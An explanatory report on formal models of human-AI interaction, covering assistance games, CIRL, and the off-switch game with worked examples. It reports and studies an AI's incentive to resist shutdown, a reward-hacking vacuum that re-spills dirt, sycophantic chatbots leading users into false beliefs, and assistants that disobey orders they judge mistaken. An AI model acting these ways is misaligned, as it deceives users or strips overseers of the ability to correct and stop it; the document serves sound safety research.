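# The Role of Formal Models of Human-AI Interaction in AI Safety Research

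## What is a formal model of human-AI interaction, and what can it be used for?

A formal model of human-AI interaction is a mathematical description of how a person and an AI system affect each other over time. It specifies what each of its two players, the human and the assistant, can see and do. (Papers also call the assistant a robot, an agent or a chatbot.) Researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, use these models to work out what happens when an assistant does not fully know the wishes of the person it serves. The best-known family is the assistance game, in which both players have the same goal but only the human knows it at the start. Researchers disagree about how much these models have contributed to safety.

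### The basic concepts

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn how to act from rewards. Take driving home as an example. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as where the car is and how much fuel it has. An *action* is something the driver can choose to do at that moment, such as turning off for a petrol station. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, and "stop for fuel whenever the tank is below a quarter" is part of one.

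A *reward function* gives each outcome a number that represents how much the person wants it. Suppose getting home by six is worth 10, getting home by seven is worth 6, and running out of fuel on the motorway is worth −50. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, starts with this principle. With these numbers, the driver should stop for fuel and arrive at seven if the chance of running out is greater than 1 in 15.

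Often part of the state is hidden, and then the decision-maker needs a *belief*, meaning a probability for each thing that might be the case. *Bayesian updating* is the rule for changing a belief when evidence comes in: multiply the probability of each possibility by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescale so that everything adds up to 1. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a case with an object in one of two rooms and a sensor that is right 85% of the time. Think of lost keys and a housemate with the same record. The belief that they are in the left-hand room starts at 0.5, and when the housemate says "left" it rises to 0.85. A second housemate, equally reliable, also says "left", and it rises to 0.97. (This works only if the two have not compared notes. If the second is just repeating the first, the belief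 should stay at 0.85, and the formula, applied blindly, gives too much confidence.)

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a problem of acting step by step when part of the situation is hidden. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions change the state, a reward function, and a rule for what the decision-maker observes. Murphy's example is a maze in which the walker sees only what is straight ahead, so a door in view might be any of several doors. The decision-maker can act optimally using only its current belief about the state, without the full history of what it saw and did. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and Murphy calls the exact calculation "wildly intractable". POMDPs are useful for AI safety because the hidden part can be a fact about a person. A cook who does not know whether a guest likes chilli faces a POMDP,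 and serving a small portion first is worthwhile partly for what it reveals about the guest's taste.

Once there are two decision-makers, the problem becomes a game. In a *common-payoff game*, both players receive the same payoff in every outcome. In the standard example, two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each gets 1 if both pull over to their own left or both to their own right, and each gets 0 if they collide. The drivers can crash even though they have no conflict of interest. A single planner steering both cars could pick either side, but, as Garrido-Merchán stresses, players who choose separately need some way to settle on the same one of several equally good plans.

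The last concept is about people. A *human model* is an assumption about how a person's behaviour depends on what the person wants, and the usual one is *Boltzmann rationality*: a person picks better options more often, with errors that become rarer as they become costlier. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it as

P(option) = exp(β × reward of that option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options.

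The number β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person almost never errs. Suppose a shopper faces two checkout queues, each minute of waiting reduces the reward by 1 unit, and β = 1. If one queue is a minute shorter, the shopper joins it 73% of the time. If it is three minutes shorter, the shopper joins it 95% of the time. The assumption is convenient but plainly a simplification. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that noise alone cannot account for all the ways people fall short of the best choice.

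### Two systems, each feeding the other

The term "formal interaction model" comes from *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a survey that takes most of its cases from recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts a person sees next. The survey defines such a model as a coupled dynamical system. A dynamical system here has an internal state, a rule for how inputs change that state, and a rule for how the state produces outputs. The human and the assistant are each such a system, and they are coupled because each one's output is the other's input.

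Dean and colleagues also require that the assistant's output change the human's internal state. A recommender that gradually learns a viewer's fixed tastes does not qualify, despite the feedback loop between them, because only the recommender changes. This condition is too strict for AI safety research. The basic assistance games hold the human's goals fixed, but they still belong in this report because each player's actions respond to the other's.

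Their own example is a viewer who gets bored. The viewer's state is an attention span. After each video, attention becomes half its old value plus the quality of the video. Watch time is quality multiplied by attention. Start with attention at 2 and show three videos, the best one first:

| Video | Quality | Attention before | Watch time | Attention after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
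| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The total watch time is 18. If the recommender shows the same three videos with the worst first, the watch times are 2, 4 and 9, and the total falls to 15, because the weak opening leaves the viewer with less attention for what follows. If attention had stayed at 2 throughout, the total would have been 12 in either order. The order matters in this model only because the assistant changes the person. To complete the feedback loop, the model needs a rule by which the recommender uses each watch time to estimate the viewer's interests and choose the next video. Dean and colleagues leave that rule unspecified.

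### Four uses

Dean and colleagues list four things to do with such a model: specify, monitor, anticipate and control.

*Specifying* an interaction means describing it, including how people react, in enough detail that a computer can run the description as a simulator. Researchers have built simulators of bank loans and college admissions to study the effects of a decision rule over many rounds.

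*Monitoring* means estimating the model's quantities from data about real people, which requires those quantities to be measurable. One large field experiment in Kenya estimated what it costs people to manipulate the information an algorithm uses to judge them. Testing a model against data is also informative when the model fails. Some recommenders are built on the assumption that a viewer's enjoyment of an item follows a fixed pattern, but researchers who tested this assumption found that it does not hold.

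To *anticipate* is to ask what would happen under conditions that do not exist yet. Here Dean and colleagues recommend simple models, which make it easier to see what drives a result. Recent work applies this approach to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, model three variables (human cognition, data quality, and the AI model's capability) and find that growing reliance on AI can tip the system into a stable state with little diversity. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writing style. In each round, an author's style becomes a weighted mix of the old style and the language model's contribution, and the language model may stay fixed, shift along with all its authors, or adapt to each one. Models this small can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how close the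 world is to a tipping point. Wu and colleagues' evidence for the tipping point in their model is a simple simulation.

Finally, a model can help people *control* an outcome, by suggesting a better quantity for an algorithm to optimise (such as what Twitter users value instead of what they click on) or by showing where changing the algorithm will not be enough and public policy is also needed. Detail is a risk here because an intervention tuned to one exact equation may fail if the equation is slightly wrong. This is a case of *misspecification*, a mismatch between what a model assumes and how people or the world actually are.

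Dean and colleagues reviewed the work on recommender systems and found that most of it uses formal models to anticipate or control, and much less uses them to specify or monitor. This is a little worrying, because monitoring is the use that compares a model with actual behaviour.

### A model to reason with, or a model to run

Across the four uses, a model can be a tool for researchers to reason about a system. It can also be a component of the system, which the assistant runs, or its developers build into its training, to interpret people. This distinction matters more for safety than the one among the four uses.

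*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of the first kind. It models how a chatbot that flatters its users could lead someone into a firm false belief. The human in the model is unsure about a yes-or-no fact and updates by Bayes' rule without error. In each round, the human voices an opinion drawn at random according to their current belief, the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one, and the human updates. With probability π, the chatbot gives the reply that best supports what the human just said, whether or not that reply is true. Otherwise, it picks a piece of evidence at random and reports it honestly. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how often the human became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

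With an honest chatbot, this almost never happened. It happened significantly more often at π = 0.1, and in half the conversations at π = 1. Restricting the chatbot to true statements helped but did not eliminate the problem, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Warning the human that the chatbot might be a flatterer did not eliminate it either, even when combined with the restriction. These equations are a tool for thinking about chatbots, not something chatbots run.

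Jeon and colleagues pursue the second kind. Their assistant uses Boltzmann rationality in reverse, inferring from a person's choice what the person probably wants. In the shopper example, an assistant might start by giving equal probability to "minds waiting", as above, and "does not care", which would make the choice of queue a coin flip. If the shopper joins a queue that is three minutes shorter, Bayesian updating raises the probability of "minds waiting" from 50% to 66%. If the shopper joins the longer queue instead, the probability drops to 9%. Jeon and colleagues show that many kinds of behaviour can be interpreted this way, including demonstrating a task, comparing two results, physically pushing a robot's arm aside, and pressing its off switch, which they treat as a choice of "stop" over "carry on".

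The same mistake has different effects when a researcher uses a model on paper and when a recommender uses it to choose videos. Suppose someone wrongly assumes that the bored viewer's attention is always 2. A researcher who does this on paper predicts a total watch time of 12, finds 18 in the logs, and fixes the model. If nobody checks the logs, the error can still do harm, but only through people who believe the paper. A recommender built on the same assumption divides each watch time by 2 to estimate how good the video was. Watch times of 6, 8 and 4 give estimates of 3, 4 and 2, so the recommender ranks the second video above the first, which was better. It then bases its recommendations on this ranking, and no step in the process flags the mistake.

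More data does not necessarily help either. If the shopper keeps joining the longer queue because a friend works at that till, the assistant's belief in "minds waiting" falls below 1% after just two trips. Experiments in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) show the same kind of error, with a robot inferring the reward function poorly when it wrongly assumed its human teacher was rational. This matters for language models because they are commonly trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches a model to produce answers that people rate highly. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), Boltzmann rationality is still the standard human model in RLHF, usually with one fixed β that treats people's errors as random noise and cannot account for systematic bias.

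### Three things a model can produce

Formal modelling may expose a failure that nobody had clearly seen, make a requirement precise, or produce a method that someone can build.

A model needs the least realism when it is used to reveal a possible failure. Chandra and colleagues argue that if even an ideal Bayesian reasoner can be misled, it is unsurprising that ordinary users are too. This argument doesn't require real people to be perfect Bayesians. It seems right, but their ideal reasoner hears only from the chatbot, and a less rational person who also talks to friends and reads a newspaper might do better. The mechanism in the model has to exist in the world for the argument to hold, but the percentages can be quite wrong.

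A *desideratum* is a property that a safe system should have, stated precisely enough to be proved or tested. Chandra and colleagues come close to stating one when they define a catastrophic spiral as reaching a set level of confidence in a falsehood within a set number of rounds. Their definition suggests a requirement that talking to the chatbot should not make a catastrophic spiral more likely than talking to an honest source would. To use such a requirement outside the model, researchers need measurable counterparts for its terms in a real system, and a person's degree of belief is hard to infer from a chat log.

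The most demanding use of a formal model is as a method. The model of the human must be accurate enough to give correct inferences, and the calculation must be feasible. Jeon and colleagues concede that exact updating over reward functions is often intractable, so practitioners approximate, for instance by fitting a neural network to people's choices. A theorem can be sound long before either requirement is met. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2022), where much of the work on assistance games began, lists among its results a proof that machines solving an assistance game allow people to switch them off. The proof applies to a machine that has already solved the game, and building one is a separate problem.

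## How does an assistance game state the alignment problem?

The alignment problem is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want. Writing those wants down as a reward function tends to go wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. It earns the most by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. In an assistance game, nobody has to write the reward function down. The assistant's payoff is the human's reward function, which the assistant has to learn about from what the human does.

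### From hidden goals to a shared game

The idea started with software assistants that sort email or find files. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) wanted a general theory of such assistants. They describe a *hidden-goal Markov decision process*, in which the user picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to reach, and then user and assistant take turns. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the user does, but not the goal, and both work for the same reward. (A shorter 2007 paper by Fern and colleagues used the same setup.) They tested their assistants with people playing two simple computer games and on finding a folder on a desktop computer, and the assistants substantially reduced the users' work.

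In this model, the developer has to supply or estimate the user's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state for each goal. The policy doesn't have to be good, but it is fixed, so the user behaves the same way whether or not the assistant has inferred their goal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started instead from *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), the inference of a reward function from someone's behaviour. They point out two flaws in using it for alignment. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that watches a person in the morning and copies their reward function will want coffee for itself. The second is that IRL treats the person as acting efficiently, as if no one were watching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A person who wanted the robot to learn would show it where the spare coffee is and what to do about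 a pot left on the hotplate, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. To model this kind of teaching and asking, they made the human a second player who chooses a policy with the assistant in mind, which gave them cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell describes CIRL as the simplest base case of an assistance game. The off-switch game, in which the human can shut the assistant down, belongs to the same family. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the CIRL paper, explained the approach to a wider audience. His slides (Russell, 2017) list three ideas: the robot's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human values, the robot is initially uncertain what those values are, and human behaviour is the best source of information about them. These became the three principles of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*,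 with "preferences" in place of "values".

The game states the first two principles directly. The third is harder to state, because inferring what people want from their behaviour requires a model of the human. The principles don't require this game, which CHAI (2020) calls "one particular formal instantiation" of the approach.

### The game, element by element

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a list of ingredients:

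M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

Their own toy example, in which a human and an assistant make office supplies, shows what each symbol stands for.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | How many paperclips and staples the human owns, and which round it is |
| A_H | The human's possible actions | Make two paperclips, one of each, or two staples: (2,0), (1,1) or (0,2) |
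| A_R | The assistant's possible actions (R for robot) | (90,0), (50,50) or (0,90) |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | No chance involved: the new items join the stock |
| Θ | The set of possible reward parameters; θ is the true one | Numbers from 0 to 1; a higher θ means a stronger liking for paperclips |
| R | The reward, given the state, both actions and θ | θ × paperclips made + (1 − θ) × staples made |
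| P₀ | The probabilities of the starting states and of the values of θ | Every θ is equally likely |
| γ | A discount factor from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less | 1, so later items count in full |

The game starts with a random draw of a state and a θ from P₀. The human sees θ and the assistant doesn't, although both know P₀. At each step both see the state, choose actions, see what the other chose and earn the same reward. The assistant's policy can depend on the states and actions so far but not on the rewards. (In the example, one look at its score would usually give θ away.)

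θ is a single number here, but it can be anything that encodes a goal. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, suggest that for a coding assistant it could be the set of tests that the finished program has to pass.

The reward function contains no bonus for teaching or learning. If the players teach and learn, they do so because it gets them more of whichever the human prefers, paperclips or staples.

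### How the game becomes a POMDP

Suppose we fix the human's policy, as Fern and colleagues do, and write π_H(a_H | s, θ) for the probability that a human with parameter θ takes action a_H in state s. The human is then no longer a player making strategic choices. From the assistant's side, the human is part of the environment, like the weather. If the assistant takes action a_R, the world moves from s to s′ with probability

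Σ π_H(a_H | s, θ) × T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), summed over the human's actions a_H.

The assistant knows everything in this formula except θ, which never changes. It therefore faces an ordinary POMDP in which θ is the hidden part of the state and the human's actions are evidence about θ. After each human action, the assistant updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule, using π_H for the probability of that action under each possible θ.

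Suppose a file-finding assistant starts with a 50% probability that its user wants a tax return and a 50% probability that the user wants holiday photos. Users open "Documents" 90% of the time when they want the tax return and 20% of the time when they want photos. If the user opens "Documents", the probability of "tax return" rises to 82%. The assistant can now offer a shortcut or wait for another click, and solving the POMDP gives the policy that best handles this trade-off. Laidlaw and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues with showing that assistance games in general can be reduced to POMDPs.

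The CIRL paper proves a different reduction, for the case where neither policy is fixed. It introduces a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ. The coordinator's problem is also a POMDP, and its hidden state has only |S| × |Θ| possible values because θ is the only private information. In most team problems that number would be far larger, because each player builds up a private history of observations. It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ.

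Even with this saving, the coordinator must choose among many instruction sheets. With three actions and ten possible values of θ, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, at every step. No such coordinator exists, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming both players to follow an agreed plan "clearly infeasible in reality".

### Paperclips and staples

In the office-supplies game the human moves first and makes two items. The assistant then makes up to a hundred, and the game ends.

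Two paperclips are worth 2θ, two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), and one of each is worth 1. A human who ignores the assistant therefore makes two paperclips if θ is above ½ and two staples if it is below. Making one of each is never strictly better, and it ties with the other options only when θ is exactly ½. The CIRL paper calls this behaviour *demonstration by expert* because it is what someone good at the task would do alone.

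The assistant gets no further information before it acts, and the paper proves that it should therefore behave as if θ were equal to the average of its belief. If that average is m, making 90 paperclips is worth 90m, making 50 of each is worth 50, and making 90 staples is worth 90(1 − m), so it should make 50 of each when m lies between 4/9 and 5/9. If the assistant sees an expert make two paperclips, it learns that θ is between ½ and 1. The average is ¾, so it makes 90 paperclips. Likewise, if the expert makes two staples, the assistant makes 90 staples. If the expert makes one of each, θ must be ½, and the assistant makes 50 of each.

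Now let the human take this into account. The totals over both rounds are:

- two paperclips, followed by 90 more: 92θ
- one of each, followed by 50 of each: 51
- two staples, followed by 90 more: 92(1 − θ)

Making one of each is best when 51 is greater than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which happens when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly between 0.446 and 0.554. A human with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02 to them, because one of each is worth only 1. But if they make two staples, the assistant makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to them, and if they make one of each, it makes the mixed batch, worth 50. So by making one of each, the human loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the assistant's.

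We should check that the assistant's replies are still the best ones when the human behaves this way. If the human chooses one of each, the assistant's belief now covers the range from 41/92 to 51/92, but the average is still ½. If the human chooses two paperclips, the average rises to about 0.78. The assistant's best replies do not change, so neither player can do better by changing only its own policy.

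Behaviour that is optimal in isolation need not be optimal in the game. In some CIRL games, the human's best response to an assistant that expects expert demonstrations is to give something other than an expert demonstration. This matters to designers because experienced users in such games have a reason to violate the learning algorithm's assumption about them.

Teaching makes little difference in this example. The human changes their action for only about 11% of the possible values of θ, and the total, averaged over all values, rises from 69 to about 69.3. The theorem shows only that such games exist. Whether teaching makes a big difference in a larger problem has to be tested.

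### A simulated lesson

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried it on a grid. For the first half of the game the human steers a robot from square to square and the assistant watches. Then the assistant starts from a random square and steers by itself. How good a square is depends on 3 or 10 features, and θ says how much each feature counts. The "human" was a program too. It played either as an expert, collecting as much reward as possible, or as a teacher, choosing the path τ that maximises

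φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path τ, so the first term is the reward collected along that path. φ_θ is the set of totals the assistant would expect from someone with the true θ. The second term penalises paths whose totals differ from φ_θ, and η sets the weight of that penalty.

In the paper's illustrated example, the grid has two good areas. The expert goes directly to the better one and stays there, so the assistant learns little beyond where the best spot is. The teacher visits both areas. Over 500 random values of θ, teaching beat expert demonstration on all three of the paper's measures. The main measure was *regret*, the reward the assistant loses by acting on its estimate of θ instead of its true value.

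So the effect doesn't depend on the exact numbers in the paperclip game. But no people took part, and the simulated teacher planned around the assistant's actual learning algorithm, which most users wouldn't know.

A follow-up experiment varied β, the parameter in Boltzmann rationality that sets how rational the assistant expects the human to be. At β = 0, the assistant treats every move as random and learns nothing. At very high β, it expects a perfect path, but many values of θ share the same perfect path, so the teacher can't show the assistant which of them is correct. Regret was lowest at intermediate values of β.

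### Reading actions as messages

A human who teaches an assistant has to think about what the assistant believes. The assistant, knowing this, has to think about what the human thinks it believes, and so on without end. The imaginary coordinator avoids this problem by settling everything in advance. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) looked for a method that real people might manage, and took one from psychologists' work on teaching.

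A *pedagogic* human chooses actions partly to reveal their preferences. A *pragmatic* assistant takes this into account when interpreting those actions. People do the same in everyday conversation. If a dinner guest says only that "the starter was lovely", the cook infers that the guest liked the main course less.

In the mathematics, the human is Boltzmann-rational, but what the human weighs up is more than the immediate reward:

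P(a_H) is proportional to exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)).

Q is the best total the team can expect from this point on, given the human's action a_H, the assistant's action a_R and the assistant's current belief b, so it includes the benefit of a better-informed assistant later. Q depends on how the assistant will update its belief, and that update depends on these same probabilities. Fisac and colleagues solve for both together, working backwards from the last step, so that the human's choices and the assistant's interpretation of them are consistent. They assume the human can tell roughly what the assistant currently believes, and they treat mistakes about this as part of the noise.

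In the test case, a human in a kitchen wants to make soup, which has no spinach in it, but the assistant initially believes the meal is salad, which does. The human can't or won't correct it, and on the second turn simply waits. An assistant that reads actions literally, as if the human assumed it already knew the recipe, fails to work out that the meal is soup. Given the same actions, a pragmatic assistant reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach by now, and concludes that the meal is soup.

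With four possible recipes, the team made the right meal this often:

| How rational the human is | Literal IRL | Pragmatic-pedagogic |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These gains are much larger than those in the paperclip game. But the cooks were simulated and behaved exactly as the assistant's human model assumed, so the table shows only how much there is to gain if that model is right. Fisac and colleagues' conclusion that value alignment is possible in practice as well as in theory is therefore too strong.

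Another difficulty, which Fisac and colleagues raise themselves, is that a game may have several best pairs of policies. Suppose a human can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue to ask for blue is the obvious convention, but pressing blue to ask for red works equally well if both players expect it. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) make the same general point in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*.

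Suppose both players in the office supplies example follow a reversed convention, in which two staples mean "please make paperclips". A human who cares only about paperclips (θ = 1) makes two worthless staples, the assistant makes 90 paperclips, and the human ends up with 90 paperclips instead of 92, a small loss. But if the human follows the normal convention while the assistant follows the reversed one, the human makes two paperclips and the assistant makes 90 staples, for a total value of only 2.

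Hadfield-Menell described this to Filan as a tension between how much a code can convey and how robust it is. A person moving around a maze could spell out their whole reward function in binary, with left for 0 and right for 1. If the assistant decodes the message wrongly, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. If the person just tries to solve the maze, the assistant learns less but only has to assume that people more or less do what they want.

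### Learning and acting together

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares the assistance game with a more familiar design, in which one module infers what the human wants and a second module acts on the result. In an assistance game, a single calculation does both. Shah explained the advantages of combining them in a podcast interview with Chauhan.

A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it now, ask her when she gets home, and then add the filling. The two-module design can't represent this plan, because its second module can't plan to ask Alice a question.

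The next benefit is in choosing which questions to ask. A module that only learns the reward function might ask what time Alice likes dinner, what colour she would paint the house, and where she would want to hide if Martians landed. The answers are all facts about her preferences, but an assistant that also plans its own future work can recognise that the Martian question can wait. Hadfield-Menell similarly told Filan that an assistant that can only design computer chips will look for information about what the human wants from a chip, without anyone telling it that the task is narrow.

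The assistant can also learn while it works. If it is loading the dishwasher and sees Alice getting out the ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl straight away. In the two-module design, it would watch her make this pie and help with the next one.

Shah says that the older design can't be fixed by alternating between learning and acting, with ten steps of each. The modules still don't communicate, so the acting module can't plan around what it is going to learn. The case for a single calculation seems right, because an assistant that can mix questions and actions can also ask all its questions first, so at its best it can't do worse than one that has to ask them first.

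Shah's own qualification, "at its best", is a big one. The paper sets out the mathematics and discusses agents that are optimal for it, but not how to build them. He also separates what a system does from how its developers train it. Training on human feedback could in principle produce a system that behaves like either design.

### What the definition leaves open

Using an assistance game requires several things that its definition doesn't provide, starting with the prior P₀. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that you could fit the prior to data for a product with many users, and that you would want it as broad as possible for a worst-case safety analysis. He also said that much of the work on assistance games lacks a rigorous way of choosing the prior.

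Evidence will usually correct a prior that is somewhat off, but not one that leaves a possibility out, because Bayesian updating multiplies and zero times anything is zero. If the human in the office-supplies game also wants the machines to be quiet, no θ between 0 and 1 represents that preference. The assistant will become more certain about paperclips and staples but never learn to keep the noise down. Hadfield-Menell's real-world example is Facebook, which he said measures how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret it.

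The basic game assumes that the human knows θ from the start and that θ never changes. Hadfield-Menell calls the first assumption "perhaps fishy". Someone who has never tried tea or coffee will pick one before knowing which they like, and an assistant that treats that choice as their preference may keep making the wrong drink. In simulations from *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), help that ignored the human's learning could be worse than no help.

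The definition also doesn't specify the human model, and the assistant's conclusions depend heavily on it. When the human makes one paperclip and one staple, an assistant that expects an expert concludes that θ is exactly ½, while one that expects a teacher concludes that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554. The CIRL paper also mentions a human who makes one of each whenever θ is between ⅓ and ⅔. An assistant expecting that human would learn much less from the same action.

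Finally, someone has to compute the assistant's policy. Formulating the problem as a POMDP defines the best policy but provides a way to find it only in small cases. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the few earlier studies mostly had around ten possible goals or fewer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, has since provided the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the same two players meet repeatedly. In 2021 Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games were "first and foremost" an analytical tool, and that the methods of the time could not track uncertainty about goals well enough for a system advanced enough to be dangerous.

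## Will an AI that is unsure what people want let them switch it off?

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". An assistant with a fixed goal usually can't achieve it once it is off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The assistant therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no survival instinct.

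In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved that, under a short list of assumptions, this incentive disappears when the assistant is unsure what the goal is. Over the following decade, other researchers changed those assumptions one at a time, so this small game is an unusually clear example of how formal work in the field proceeds.

### Act, switch off or wait

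The assistant is considering one action, say booking a hotel for the human. The booking is worth u to the human. The human knows u, while the assistant has only a probability for each value u might take. Both want whatever is best for the human. The assistant moves first and has three options:

- It can book without asking. This is worth E[u], the average of u over the assistant's belief. Bypassing the human like this counts as disabling the off switch.
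- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the booking and wait. The human then either allows it, which is worth u, or switches the assistant off, which is worth 0.

A rational human allows the booking whenever u is at least 0. Waiting therefore yields max(u, 0), the larger of u and 0, and its expected value to the assistant is E[max(u, 0)]. Since max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0, waiting is on average at least as good as either alternative. If the assistant thinks u could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

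Suppose u is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Booking without asking is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting is worth 6, because the human blocks the booking in the bad case. Waiting is still better if the assistant is 99% sure that the booking is good, but only slightly, since booking is then worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9. Many of the problems in later papers arise because this difference becomes so small.

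The proof works only if being switched off is connected to u. If lightning switched the assistant off half the time regardless of u, waiting would be worth only 1. A human pressing the switch is different because it is evidence that the booking was a bad idea.

### People who press the wrong button

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. They allow a good booking with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

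0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. A more confident assistant tolerates fewer mistakes:

| Chance that the booking is good | Value of booking without asking | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Waiting is better while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

When the possible gain and loss are the same size, as here, the assistant waits as long as the human is less likely than the assistant to be wrong. This is often what we would want. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

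They also work out the incentive for a Boltzmann-rational human, assuming that the assistant's belief about u is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the assistant).

The slope measures how quickly the probability that the human allows the action rises with u. The first term is large when the assistant is unsure and the human's choices track u. The second term is the loss the assistant would expect if the human overruled it at random.

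If designers make the assistant too unsure, it can't tell which action to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

Neither the bell curve nor Boltzmann rationality is essential. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any belief about u and any pattern of human error. They show that the assistant's choice depends on just five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the human's chance of choosing correctly in each of the two cases. Waiting beats acting when the harm the human is expected to block exceeds the benefit the human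 is expected to block by mistake. (The main theorem as printed contains a slip, but the proof has the right formula.)

This matters when the stakes are lopsided. Suppose an action is 99% likely to gain 10 and 1% likely to lose 500, and the human is wrong 30% of the time. Asking the human prevents an expected harm of 0.01 × 0.7 × 500 = 3.5 and forgoes an expected benefit of 0.99 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.97, so the assistant should ask. An assistant that correctly estimates a possible disaster will consult even a fairly unreliable person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related result for an assistant that estimates u from a human's message: if the human is not fully rational, the assistant leaves its off switch enabled only if it is somewhat uncertain about u.

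In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study an AI assistant whose human gives it one order after another. The assistant can follow each order or do what it thinks the human wants, based on all the orders so far. They prove that the best possible assistant obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. If the human makes mistakes, the assistant does better by sometimes disobeying. In their simulations, the assistant became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the optimal orders.

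### An assistant that is wrong about the goal

So far, the assistant has been uncertain about the reward function, but the true one was among the possibilities it considered, and it knew how often people err. Milli and colleagues also tested an assistant whose reward function lacked features that the human cared about. It obeyed less than it should have, and the human could be worse off than with an assistant that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the assistant more obedient. They advise erring on the side of too many features.

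An AI can disobey an order because its model of human preferences leaves out the one behind the order. Suppose a heating controller can turn the heat down, leave it alone or turn it up, and it assumes that the human wants either more heat or less. It can't represent a person who likes the room as it is, so leaving the heat alone is never the single best option under its assumptions. Whenever the human orders it to leave the heat alone, it concludes that the order must be a mistake.

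Milli and colleagues suggest a test for such gaps. The assistant obeys, say, the first ten orders and checks whether its own model would have led it to do the same. If it often would not have, the model is probably missing something, and the assistant should keep obeying. In simulation, the test helped when the model was missing features and did no harm when it wasn't.

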